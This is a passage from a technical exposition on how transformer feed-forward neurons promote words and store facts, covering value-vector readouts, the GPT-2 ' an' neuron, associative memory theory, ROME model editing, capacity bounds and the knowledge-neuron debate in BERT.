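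The lists also predict the effect of forcing a neuron to be active. Geva and colleagues picked ten GPT-2 values with top words such as "safe", "thank" and "peaceful", and fixed their activations at 3 while the model continued 1,225 prompts that tend to produce toxic text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, while a filter that blocked banned words only reduced it to 46.9%. Perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3, so the model became somewhat worse at ordinary prediction. The experiment is good evidence that these values push the output towards the words in their lists, but it doesn't show when the model activates them by itself.

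### Promotion or elimination

Neurons can move a word to the top of the ranking by raising its score or by lowering the scores of its rivals. The 2020 study raised the possibility that a layer sometimes vetoes the leading word. Geva and colleagues looked for evidence in 2,000 passages from Wikipedia, using the Wikipedia model and a larger GPT-2 with 24 layers. In each layer, they considered the ten neurons with the largest outputs, measured by the size of the activation times the length of the value. These ten are 0.24% of a layer's neurons but typically account for about 5% of the summed size of the layer's neuron outputs.

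They compared two kinds of event. In a saturation event, a feed-forward layer moves the model's eventual prediction to the top of the ranking, where it stays. In an elimination event, a layer pushes the top word down the ranking. The table gives the scores that the ten neurons added to the promoted or demoted word, averaged over events.

| Model | Event | Highest | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
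| GPT-2, 24 layers | saturation | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
| GPT-2, 24 layers | elimination | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |
| Wikipedia model | saturation | 1.2 | below 0.01 | −0.8 |
| Wikipedia model | elimination | 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.5 |

When a word rises to the top, at least one neuron strongly raises its score. The ten neurons' average effect on a word that loses first place is close to zero, so they do not seem to lower its score directly. Geva and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers work by promoting words, and that a leading word loses its place because others overtake it.

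The difference between 8.5 and 4.0 is hard to dismiss, but the argument from near-zero averages is weaker because zero has no special meaning on this scale. If a word gains 0.1 while most of the vocabulary gains 1, its score falls relative to most other words. Comparing each word's score with the vocabulary average, or with the score of the word that replaced it, would be more informative.

The pattern also fails in the last two layers of GPT-2 and the last three of the Wikipedia model, where some neurons push the leading word down very strongly. Geva and colleagues traced the extreme scores to fewer than 2% of the values. Some of these values, in the upper layers, promote rare words, which can leave the order of the top-ranked words unchanged. Others, found throughout the network, promote very common words. Both groups are active mostly on inputs of three tokens or fewer, or where the next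 token is easy to guess, such as the full stop at the end of a sentence.

### The " an" neuron

Neuron 892 in layer 31 of GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, is one of the clearest cases of a neuron that writes a single word. GPT-2 has to predict " a" or " an" before it produces the noun that follows (the space is part of the token). Given a prompt about picking fruit from an apple tree, the model assigned " an" a probability of 64%. When "lemon" replaced "apple" in the prompt, the model assigned " a" a higher probability than " an".

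They then ran the lemon prompt again but set one neuron at a time to its activation from the apple prompt, a method called activation patching. Restoring neuron 892 alone recovered 50% of the difference between the scores for " an" and " a". Restoring the whole feed-forward layer recovered 49%, so the layer's other neurons had almost no net effect. Because the model exponentiates scores to get probabilities, half the difference in scores corresponds to the square root of the change in odds. If switching from lemon to apple made " an" 100 times more likely relative to " a", this neuron would account for a factor of 10.

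The neuron's value explains the effect because its static score for " an" is far higher than for most other tokens. The few other tokens with unusually high scores include "An", " An" and "an". No other neuron in the model has as high a score for " an". In a test on about 10 million tokens of varied text, " an" was the model's top prediction more often as the neuron's activation rose, and at the highest activations it was always the top prediction.

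We can't infer much about typical neurons from one prompt and one well-chosen neuron. A similar search for a neuron that writes " though" found one that also promotes " however", and its activation was a much less reliable sign that the model would predict either token. The " an" neuron's key is also strongly aligned with " an", which suggests that the neuron partly amplifies a prediction that earlier layers have already begun to make. How the model predicts that a vowel is coming remains unexplained.

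### Several concepts in one value

Most values don't have such a clear list, and a list of top words may leave out part of what a value contains. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduced ROTATE, a method for splitting a neuron's vectors into parts. It relies on kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few words have extreme scores and the rest are close to average. ROTATE searches for a direction close to the original vector but with higher kurtosis, records it as a "vocabulary channel", hides the words that stand out in it, and searches again. After 50 rounds, the channels together closely reproduce the original vector.

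One neuron in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, has a value with one channel that suppresses words about riding, another that promotes "mother", "father" and "parent", and a third that suppresses words about mechanics. A neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has channels for following, orders and submission, which are more closely related.

To test whether channels are separable, Avrahamy and colleagues multiplied a value by 400, inserted it into the model in place of a token's vector, and had the model generate text from it. When they removed one channel from the value beforehand, the share of that channel's words in the generated text fell by 87% to 90%. Removing a different channel raised the share by 14% to 24% on average, with wide variation.

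The weights are still fixed, and a neuron writes all its output channels at once whenever it is active. A value's content can therefore be constant without being about a single topic, in which case a label such as "riding" would describe only part of it.

It is less certain how much the channels matter for the prediction. By the formula above, a word's factor depends only on its score under the whole value, where the channels may reinforce or cancel one another. Avrahamy and colleagues took the gate vectors of 20 Gemma neurons and checked where a channel's top words rank in the full vector's list. Only 3% were among the first 200, and the median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000, near the middle. They present this as evidence that ROTATE finds words the usual readout misses. If output vectors behave the same way, the neuron would barely change those words' scores directly, and the channels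 could affect the prediction only through later layers that read them separately.

### Adding and subtracting the same value

A strongly negative activation in a gated neuron inverts every factor exp(hᵢ vᵢ · e_w), so the neuron promotes the words that a positive activation would suppress. Avrahamy and colleagues give the example of neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B. In computer code with comparison and minus signs, its activation reached +2.76, and it promoted words such as "negative" and "positive". In a sentence with the phrase "it wasn't until 1817", its activation was −4.53, and it promoted "wasn't", "until" and "wait". For a word with a static score of 0.5, the neuron would multiply the unnormalised probability by about 4 in the first text and by about 0.1 in the second.

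Gerstner and Schütze found similar cases in OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. One neuron promotes "when" if its activation is negative and suppresses it if its activation is positive. The activation is negative where the text calls for a time expression but the stream does not yet favour "when". For many of the neurons they studied, though, the strongest activations of one sign were much larger in magnitude than those of the other, and often easier to interpret.

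A gated neuron may also not promote any content consistently. Suppose its value points in the opposite direction to its key, and the gate is open. If the stream contains a positive amount of the key's direction, the neuron subtracts some of it. If the amount is negative, the activation is negative too, and the neuron adds some back. In both cases, the neuron shrinks the stream's component in that direction, so it is better described by this operation than by a list of words.

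Gerstner and Schütze measured the angle between each neuron's key and value in 12 gated models. In the early and middle layers, the two tend to point in similar directions, so neurons strengthen what they detect. In the last layers, they tend to point in opposite directions. The two are seldom closely aligned or directly opposed. Gerstner and Schütze note that earlier work on GPT-2, which has no gates, found opposed keys and values mostly in the early layers. The 2022 promotion account may therefore need revising for current models, since Geva and colleagues tested only models without gates.

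GPT-2 also has a weak form of sign reversal. Geva and colleagues observed that neurons with negative activations are sometimes among the ten largest contributors in a layer, presumably because a long value vector makes up for the small activation.

### Outputs that help one task and hurt another

*More Than Memory* (Yang, 2026) uses "signed" differently, to mean that a layer's output can push towards or away from the correct answer. Yang tested four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on retrieving a fact from a long text. The question shared words with the relevant sentence in the literal version of the task, but had few words in common with that sentence in the semantic version. Yang multiplied the output of one feed-forward layer at a time by numbers from 0 to 2, and measured the gap between the scores of the correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer.

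Removing the output of some layers improved results, and doubling it made them worse. If the layers only supplied stored information, removing their output should not help. Yang calls these layers suppressors. The final layer was a suppressor in seven of the eight combinations of model and task. Yang suggests that it adds competing continuations, such as common words, just before the model makes its prediction. This agrees with the strong negative scores that Geva and colleagues found in the last layers of older models.

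Sixty of the 100 layers changed category between the literal and semantic tasks, counting those that moved into or out of a "weak or mixed" category. For 20 layers, cutting the output to a quarter clearly helped on one task and clearly hurt on the other. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, weakening layer 15 made literal retrieval worse and semantic retrieval better.

The reversals are compatible with fixed values. Different texts activate different neurons, so the same layer adds different vectors to the stream. Even the same output can help in one text and hurt in another, just as the " an" neuron helps before "apple" and would hurt before "lemon". Yang scaled whole layers, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations or show whether any single neuron reversed its effect. It does show that a layer's usefulness for a task can't be determined from its values alone, because usefulness also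 depends on which neurons are active and which answer is correct.

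## The layer as one distributed associative memory

In the slot model, each neuron holds one entry, so a layer's capacity grows with its number of neurons. Lu, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe the layer this way in *Locas* and add neurons to give a model new memories. An older theory instead spreads every memory over the whole layer. Each association slightly changes all the weights, and the changes add up in a single matrix, so no part of the matrix belongs to any one association.

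### Memories that add up

In *Correlation Matrix Memories*, Kohonen (1972) wanted a memory that could retrieve data by content and tolerate failures, as holograms do. In *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, Anderson (1972) wanted to model how one group of brain cells learns to respond to another. Both associated two patterns of activity by changing each connection in proportion to the product of the activities at its two ends. Anderson called his memory "interactive" because the patterns interact in storage.

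Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to feed-forward layers in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* and noted that it differs from the per-neuron view of Geva and colleagues. "Key" and "value" have different meanings here. A key k is the whole list of activations that the neurons produce on some text, 3,072 numbers in GPT-2 Small. A value v is the vector that the layer should write in response. The memory is the output matrix W, which has one column for each neuron, and that column is the neuron's value in the slot-memory view. The first half of the layer only turns the residual stream into a key.

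To store N pairs, one adds up N matrices:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + v_N k_Nᵀ

Each term is an outer product, a table whose entry in row a and column b is the a-th number in v times the b-th number in k. To recall a value, one multiplies W by its key:

Wk₁ = v₁(k₁ · k₁) + v₂(k₂ · k₁) + … + v_N(k_N · k₁)

If k₁ has length 1, the first term is v₁. Kohonen calls the other terms crosstalk. They vanish if the keys are orthogonal, meaning their dot products are zero.

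Take a layer with two neurons and the earlier vocabulary, with (1, 0) for "tea" and (0, 1) for "coffee". Let the key (0.6, 0.8) stand for "tea" and the key (0.8, −0.6) for "coffee". The keys are orthogonal, and the sum of the two outer products is

W = [0.6 0.8; 0.8 −0.6]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The first key gives (0.36 + 0.64, 0.48 − 0.48) = (1, 0), which is exactly "tea", and the second gives exactly "coffee". But neuron 1's column is (0.6, 0.8) and neuron 2's is (0.8, −0.6), and neither is the vector for "tea" or "coffee". Each neuron holds part of both associations. Slot memory is the special case in which every key has only one active neuron, so that each outer product fills a single column.

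If the second key is instead (1, 0), its dot product with the first is 0.6. Recall then gives (1, 0.6) for the first key and (0.6, 1) for the second. The right word still has the highest score, but its lead has shrunk from 1 to 0.4.

Such overlap must be common in real layers. ReLU activations are never negative, so two ReLU keys are orthogonal only if no neuron is active in both. Geva and colleagues found at least a tenth of the neurons active on a typical input. One remedy is to choose the W that minimises the total squared recall error instead of adding outer products. For the two overlapping keys, W = [0 1.25; 1 −0.75] recalls both words exactly. Recall is perfect only while there are no more keys than neurons, and after that some error usually remains.

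### Writing a new fact into the matrix

Meng and colleagues tested the theory by editing the matrix. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes one association, such as the Space Needle's location from Seattle to Paris, and is meant to leave everything else unchanged.

Let K be the matrix whose columns are all the keys already stored, and V the matrix of their values. ROME assumes that W minimises the squared error ‖WK − V‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

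WC = VKᵀ, where C = KKᵀ

The edited matrix W′ should minimise the same error, but under the condition that it maps the new key k′ exactly to the new value v′. The standard method for such problems introduces a vector Λ of multipliers, one for each coordinate of the output, and gives

W′C = VKᵀ + Λk′ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes VKᵀ. Multiplying by the inverse of C then gives the edit:

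W′ = W + Λuᵀ, with u = C⁻¹k′

The condition W′k′ = v′ fixes the multipliers:

Λ = (v′ − Wk′) / (u · k′)

The numerator of Λ is the difference between what the layer should write and what it writes now. The vector u distributes the change over the neurons. C⁻¹ turns u away from combinations of activations that are common in other text; if stored keys were spread evenly in all directions, u would be k′. The denominator scales the change so that k′ produces exactly the intended output. The edit has rank one because every neuron's column moves along the same vector Λ, by an amount that u sets for each neuron.

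By the same formula, the edit changes the layer's output for any other key h by Λ(u · h), so it most affects texts that activate neurons in a similar pattern. In the toy memory with orthogonal keys, changing "tea" to "coffee" for the first key turns W into [0 0; 1.4 0.2]. Both columns change, but the second key still gives exactly "coffee". An input that activates only neuron 1 overlaps with the edited key, so its output changes from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4).

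Because VKᵀ cancels, Meng and colleagues can compute the edit without knowing which facts the matrix holds. They estimate C from activations on Wikipedia text. For k′ they average the activations at the last token of the subject's name, "Space Needle", over 50 short random contexts. For v′ they optimise an output vector so that the model answers "Paris" without changing how it continues "Space Needle is a".

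The edit formula makes W′k′ equal v′ for any starting matrix, including one that stores no facts, so the new answer to the edited prompt is weak evidence for the associative memory theory. The model's responses to other prompts are more informative.

### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact. They ran the model on each prompt in three ways. The first run was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, which usually stopped the model from giving the right answer. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal vector to its value from the first run. If the right answer came back, that vector carried information the model needed.

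Across 1,000 facts the model completed correctly, the average probability of the right answer was 27.0% in the normal run and 8.5% with noise. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15 (of 48), at the last token of the subject's name, raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average, almost half of the drop caused by the noise. The effect of restoration peaked again just before the prediction, which was unsurprising.

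They then restored only the outputs of feed-forward layers or only those of attention layers. At the last subject token, feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs 1.6. In another test, they restored the stream in an early layer but held the later feed-forward outputs at their noisy values, and the benefit disappeared. Both results suggest that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network are important while the model processes the subject's name.

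The evidence for any single layer is much weaker. Restoring one feed-forward output generally had a negligible effect. The 6.6 points come from restoring ten consecutive layers at once, centred on layer 17. Individual cases can also differ from the average. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", not "Player". Because the method restores activations, it shows where information passes through the network but not which weights supplied it.

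### What the edits achieved

To test the edits, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements with paraphrases and questions about similar subjects. They made each edit on a fresh copy of the model. The table gives results for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL. The first two columns show how often the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The last column shows how often it still gave the correct answer the higher probability for neighbouring subjects, such as other buildings in the same city.

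| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Only ROME did well in all three columns. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model generated text saying that he had invented the first vaccine, and it still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy. Fifteen volunteers judged ROME's texts more consistent with the inserted facts than those from limited fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent. The edits also worked in only one direction. Changing the model's output about the Space Needle does not change which landmark it names for Seattle.

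*The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) reports a more serious problem. A single ROME edit could leave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, unable to write coherent text. The cause was largely a programming fault, which *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) traces to code that used inconsistent keys in different parts of the update. In one model, using consistent keys lowered the worst perplexity after the harmful edits from about 26,000 to 71. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) describes a corrected version that made 5,000 edits in a row to GPT-J without a collapse.

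Problems remained even with correct code. *ALOE* (2026) compared editing methods over long series of edits. On two Llama models, ROME and its successor MEMIT, which spreads edits over several layers, lost almost all their effect. On Qwen3-8B, ROME's edits carried over to paraphrases, but the model's answers to unrelated prompts changed so much that its stability score was at most 0.20 out of 1. *MedKIT* (2026) tested editing methods on medical knowledge and also found that the ones that change parameters altered neighbouring facts and damaged general abilities. Methods that supply the new fact as text, without changing parameters, did negligible damage.

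The formula for side effects makes some of this unsurprising, because every edit adds another Λ(u · h) to the output for every other key. Each addition can be small, but thousands of them can add up. The theory doesn't predict how soon they become harmful, and the large differences between models remain unexplained.

Edits also fail to spread to facts that depend on them. After an edit that places the Space Needle in Paris, the model should also place it in France. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) describes RippleEdits, a benchmark for such consequences that covers logically implied facts, questions that combine two facts, and other names for the same subject. According to *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026), editing methods generally handle these ripple effects poorly,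 and methods like ROME are particularly prone to overfitting to the subject. The choice of key may be partly responsible. ROME takes k′ from the subject's name, before the model has processed which property is being asked about, so any question about the Space Needle can trigger the new value.

### Does a successful edit show where the fact was?

Many readers took ROME's success as evidence that the edited layer had stored the original fact. The argument has two premises.

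1. Editing the layer changes the fact: the model gives the new answer in various wordings and leaves other facts alone.
2. An edit can do this only in a layer that stores the fact.

If both premises hold, the edited layer stores the fact. The first is roughly true of single edits if "the fact" means a sentence and its paraphrases, but much less true if changing a fact includes changing what follows from it.

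The second premise is doubtful even before any experiment. Many layers add to the residual stream between the subject's name and the answer, so a strong enough addition from one layer could outweigh the others' contributions. This would change the model's answer without changing what the other layers store.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues (2023) tested the premise on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Meng and colleagues had found that, on average, tracing located facts in the middle layers and editing worked best there. Hase and colleagues asked whether the two also agreed for individual facts. Tracing placed many facts outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit. If edits work by replacing what a layer stores, editing a fact should work best in the layers where tracing locates it.

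Hase and colleagues found that a larger tracing effect did not generally mean a more successful edit. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of the edit was slightly negative, at −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. Across nine layers, the choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variance in edit success. Adding each fact's tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

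One objection is that tracing had little variance to explain. ROME achieved 99% of the possible improvement at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so much of the 94.7% may reflect the last layer's poor results. But they obtained similar results when they measured success by paraphrases or by neighbouring subjects. The near-perfect scores are also a problem for the second premise, because eight layers spread across the network are unlikely to each be the only place where one fact is stored.

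They then looked for a kind of edit whose success tracing would predict. They tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and training the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject's name, which closely imitates the tracing experiment. Only the last showed a clear relationship with the tracing results, and tracing still explained only an additional 3% of the variance.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and some happen to do so, but an edit to another layer can override them. Meng and colleagues had also conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact equally well. If that is right, ROME's success shows that a layer can hold such an association, but not that it held the original one. Hase and colleagues do not reject causal tracing, but argue that it addresses a different question, which is where representations carry information. They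 caution that their results cover short factual prompts and two models of up to 6 billion parameters.

More recent work supports the idea that edits override old facts rather than erase them. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that a single pruning mask, which removes a fixed selection of weights, can reverse ROME and MEMIT edits to many different facts in GPT-2 XL. This would be hard if the edits had erased the old facts. An old fact can survive a ROME edit because the edited matrix W′ is the old matrix plus a correction, so anything that weakens the correction lets the old answer return.

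### How many facts fit

Other researchers have studied how much a distributed memory could hold. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) give each of N inputs a random key, which is a vector of length 1 in d dimensions, and give each possible answer a random vector of the same kind. They count an association as stored if the right answer gets the highest score, even if the output doesn't exactly equal the stored value.

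This looser standard lets the memory store many more items. When the memory recalls one item, the right answer gets a score of about 1. Each of the other N − 1 items adds crosstalk equal to the product of two dot products. Dot products between random vectors of length 1 are typically about 1/√d in size, so each contribution is about 1/d. The contributions have random signs and partly cancel, so they total about √N/d. The right answer therefore has the highest score until N approaches d². Exact recall with orthogonal keys is limited to d items, because no more than d vectors can be orthogonal in d dimensions.

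A memory that tolerates crosstalk can store far more associations than one that avoids it. For d = 768, the capacity rises from 768 associations to several hundred thousand, before allowing for logarithmic factors that lower the second number. The outer products are then in superposition, with many more of them than there are dimensions.

Nichani and colleagues prove that a matrix with d² parameters can store about d² associations, up to powers of log N, if every input has a different answer. If inputs share answers, the capacity can be as low as d. For example, if thousands of inputs share the answer "France", each adds to the score of "France" whenever its key overlaps slightly with the current one, and each contribution is about 1/√d, instead of the 1/d it would be if the answers were different. A full feed-forward layer with m neurons can store about md associations, up to powers of log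 N, because its nonlinear function can separate the keys further.

They also trained small memories and found that the number of parameters needed grew in proportion to N log N. In a one-layer transformer that had to pick out a subject and a relation from among irrelevant tokens, either the attention parameters or the feed-forward parameters could store the facts, and a trained model could make up for having fewer of one with more of the other. Capacity alone is therefore no reason to expect a model to store all its facts in its feed-forward layers.

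The powers of log N can make a large difference. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* that the 2024 guarantee for feed-forward layers falls short of the theoretical optimum by a factor of up to the eleventh power of log F, where F is the number of facts. For a thousand facts, that power is more than a billion, so the guarantee is of little use for layers of realistic size. Dugan and colleagues designed layers that come much closer to the optimum. They also found that capacity depends on how easily the answers' vectors can be told apart, and their measure of this separability closely predicted how large both designed and trained layers needed to be.

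Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, reach the optimal rate for random keys and values with a simple gated layer. They study the margin, the gap between the score of the right answer and that of its closest rival, and show that it is at least

1 − C√(F log F / (md))

where C is a constant. The 1 is the signal and the rest is crosstalk. The layer can therefore store F facts with a number of parameters proportional to F log F, and no method can do better than this rate if each parameter holds a fixed number of bits. If C were 1, a layer with GPT-2 Small's dimensions would have room for about 190,000 facts, or some 60 per neuron. The true constant may be quite different, and GPT-2 has no gates, so this is only an illustration of scale. A slot memory of the same size, with one fact per neuron, would hold 3,072.

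Inside a transformer, a positive margin isn't enough for reliable recall, because attention gives the layer a noisy version of the key. Garcia and colleagues found that a layer could store every fact correctly and still be unreliable until its margins were well above zero. Real embeddings are also more crowded than random ones, which lowers the capacity further.

Garcia and colleagues also prove that any feed-forward layer is exactly equivalent to an associative memory of examples. The examples can be almost any sufficiently large set of inputs, and they need not be facts or anything the model saw in training. The proof takes the layer's own outputs on those inputs as the stored values and uses an inverse matrix, much like ROME's C⁻¹, to correct for overlap. Like the exact sum over groups of neurons in Balogh's work, the equivalence is algebraic and does not identify what a trained layer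 has stored.

In one experiment relevant to editing, they built a one-layer transformer that looked up who wrote a book in a separately trained feed-forward layer, so the location of the facts was known. When 10% of the facts changed, replacing the whole layer with one trained on the revised list gave an editing score of 0.999. AlphaEdit, the best of the existing editing methods, scored 0.550. Edits can therefore do poorly in a layer that contains the fact, and they can succeed in layers where tracing does not find it, as in GPT-J. Both results are reasons not to use an edit's success as a test of where a fact is stored.

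### What the theory predicts about neurons

In a distributed memory, a neuron need not have a readable meaning. Its column in W is the sum of contributions from every fact whose key involves it, and may resemble none of them. Rotating the space of activations and adjusting W to match would leave recall unchanged, so individual neurons have no special status in the second half of the layer. Only the first half, where the function f acts on each neuron separately, could give them special status. The theory takes the keys as given, so it does not explain what makes a neuron active.

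Readable neurons would not refute the theory, because slot memory is a special case of it. Removing neurons is a better test. Deleting a neuron destroys only one entry in a slot memory, but slightly damages many facts in a distributed one. Deleting neuron 1 from the toy memory with orthogonal keys lowers the right word's score from 1 to 0.64 for the first key and to 0.36 for the second, but both words still come first. Deleting neuron 2 instead makes the first key wrongly produce "coffee". With only two neurons, each carries a large share of both associations, but among thousands the share can be tiny.

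Kohonen calculated how well such memories survive damage. For a single stored pattern whose key has m entries of +1 or −1, keeping a random fraction w of the weights adds a relative error of √((1 − w)/(wm)). With 3,072 entries, losing half the weights would cause an error of about 2%. Kohonen also simulated a memory with 140 inputs and 4,000 connections, placed at random among 19,460 possible pairs. It stored two patterns and could reconstruct most of either one from a part. With many patterns, crosstalk adds to the error, so a memory near its capacity would be less robust.

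Capacity is a second test of the theory. Dugan and colleagues cite several studies that found trained language models store facts at the optimal rate, in proportion to their number of parameters up to a logarithmic factor. Storing one fact per neuron would be far less efficient, using about 1,500 parameters per fact in GPT-2 Small's feed-forward layers and more in wider models. These measurements are good evidence against the strictest form of slot memory, but they cover whole models, including attention, and do not show how any particular layer arranges its facts. The case for distributed memory would be weaker if researchers could regularly remove one fact, and little else, by switching off a handful of neurons, as the idea of "knowledge neurons" suggests.

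## Whether single neurons store facts

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) proposed that a few feed-forward neurons express each fact a model has learned, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. They started from the slot model and added the claim that some slots hold facts.

They tested the idea on BERT, which has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each, like GPT-2 Small. Unlike GPT-2, BERT learns to fill in a blank using the text on both sides. Their 27,738 facts covered 34 relations, such as "capital of", with about nine phrasings per relation. They looked only at neurons at the position of the blank, where BERT produces the answer.

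For each phrasing of a fact, they scored how much every neuron contributed to the correct answer and kept those with more than a fifth of the top score. They then kept only the neurons that passed this threshold for most phrasings. The phrasings share a fact but differ in wording, so this step should remove neurons that respond to the wording.

This left 4.13 neurons per fact on average, most of them in the top layers. Dai and colleagues adjusted the recurrence threshold for each relation until the average fell between two and five, so the number is not evidence that a fact needs only about four neurons.

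### Integrated gradients

The scores come from integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, developed for dividing a network's output among its inputs. The gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly, and it can mislead where the output has levelled off. Their example is

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

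which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

Integrated gradients start from a baseline representing the absence of the input, here x = 0. The method averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, then multiplies that average by the distance between them. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5, and 0.5 × 2 gives the correct contribution of 1. With several inputs, all of them change together along the path, and their contributions add up to the total change in the output.

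Dai and colleagues applied this to one neuron at a time. Let P(w) be the probability of the correct answer when the neuron's activation is set to w, and let a be its actual activation. The neuron's score is

Attr = a × ∫₀¹ P′(ta) dt

where P′ is the gradient of P and t runs from 0 to 1. They approximated the integral by averaging the gradient at 20 evenly spaced points.

Neuron 3 in the toy ReLU layer from the first section has an activation of 1, and the model gives "coffee" a probability of 95%. The gradient of that probability with respect to the activation falls from 0.39 when the neuron is off to 0.09 at its full activation. Using only the final gradient would attribute 9 percentage points to the neuron, while averaging the gradient over 20 steps attributes 21.4, close to the exact integral of 22.2.

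Zeroing the neuron lowers the probability by the same amount, from 95% to 73%. The two must agree because integrating a gradient gives the total change, P(a) − P(0). The score as Dai and colleagues define it therefore estimates the effect of ablating that one neuron. It has the same weakness as single ablations. Neurons 1 and 3 score about 22 points each, but zeroing both lowers the probability by 68 points. If both activations had moved together along the path, each neuron would have scored 34.

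### Suppression and amplification

Dai and colleagues tested the neurons they had found by setting the neurons' activations to zero or doubling them. For comparison, they selected a second group in the same way but scored neurons by activation alone.

| | Knowledge neurons | Neurons chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Change in the correct answer's probability, activations set to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
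| Change in the correct answer's probability, activations doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |
| Neurons shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Neurons shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |

The changes are relative, so a drop of 29% would take a probability of 50% to about 35%.

The suppression result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method selects neurons by estimating how much ablating them would lower the answer's probability. Doubling the activations is a better test because it goes beyond the range that the score covers. The comparison group is also weak. Its average activation was between 2.2 and 2.5 on every kind of text, including random sentences, and few people would expect such neurons to carry a particular fact.

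Dai and colleagues also tested the neurons on sentences from the web. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 on sentences that contained both the subject and the answer, with the answer blanked out, and 0.019 on sentences that contained the subject, with a random word blanked out. The neurons for Ireland's capital averaged 5.77 on "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland" but 1.27 on a sentence that called Dublin an iconic destination. These neurons seem to respond to the relation as well as to the two names.

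Editing gave mixed results. Dai and colleagues subtracted the old answer's embedding from the neurons' values and added eight times the embedding of a new answer. The new answer became the top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. In another experiment, they zeroed the values of 20 neurons that recurred across facts about places of birth. Perplexity on those facts roughly doubled, from 1,450 to 2,996, while perplexity on other relations rose by only 1.1%.

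### Influence, specificity and storage

The phrase "knowledge neuron" can cover three different claims about a neuron:

- It influences the answer, so changing its activation changes the answer's probability.
- It is specific to the fact, so changing it affects this fact much more than others.
- It stores the fact, so its own weights supply the link between, for example, Ireland and Dublin.

The experiments on BERT support the claim that these neurons influence the model's answers. They also support quite well the claim that the neurons are specific to a relation, since facts with different relations share almost no neurons and erasing one relation mostly spares the others. It is less clear that the neurons are specific to a single fact. Two facts with the same relation share on average 1.23 of their roughly four neurons, and the test on web sentences doesn't separate the fact from its answer.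 BERT was filling in some other word in the control sentences, so a neuron that responds whenever "Dublin" is the likely answer would have passed. Sentences about other subjects with the same answer, such as the birthplace of a writer born in Dublin, would have been a better control.

Storage is the hardest of the three to establish. Suppose earlier layers have already written the direction for "Dublin" into the residual stream at the blank, and a later neuron's key and value both point in this direction. The neuron then amplifies an answer already there. Zeroing it would make "Dublin" less likely and leave most other facts unaffected, even though its weights contain nothing about Ireland. The " an" neuron in GPT-2 Large seems to work partly this way. Most of the knowledge neurons in BERT are in the top layers, at the position of the answer, where one would expect such amplifiers.

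Experiments with ROME showed that changing one layer can override a fact the model stores elsewhere, so successful edits don't establish whether single neurons store facts either.

### The same method finds neurons for grammar

The results of Dai and colleagues would be better evidence that neurons store facts if their method found only facts. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the method to grammar. They gave BERT sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", in which "those" is correct and "that" is not, and searched for neurons that contributed to predicting the correct word.

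They found one neuron for singular words and one for plural words. The plural neuron, in layer 9 counting from 0, appeared in the results for every combination of "these" or "those" with a noun. The singular neuron, in layer 10, appeared for 93% of the combinations with "this" and 75% of those with "that". Zeroing the plural neuron also made "two", "both" and "several" less likely, although the search had not included these words.

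Niu and colleagues found that, by their measures, grammatical patterns were about as localised as facts, and that the neurons for both were in the same top layers. Dai and colleagues had tried to filter out neurons for grammar by comparing different phrasings of the same fact, but a neuron that contributes to every phrasing will pass this filter whatever it responds to.

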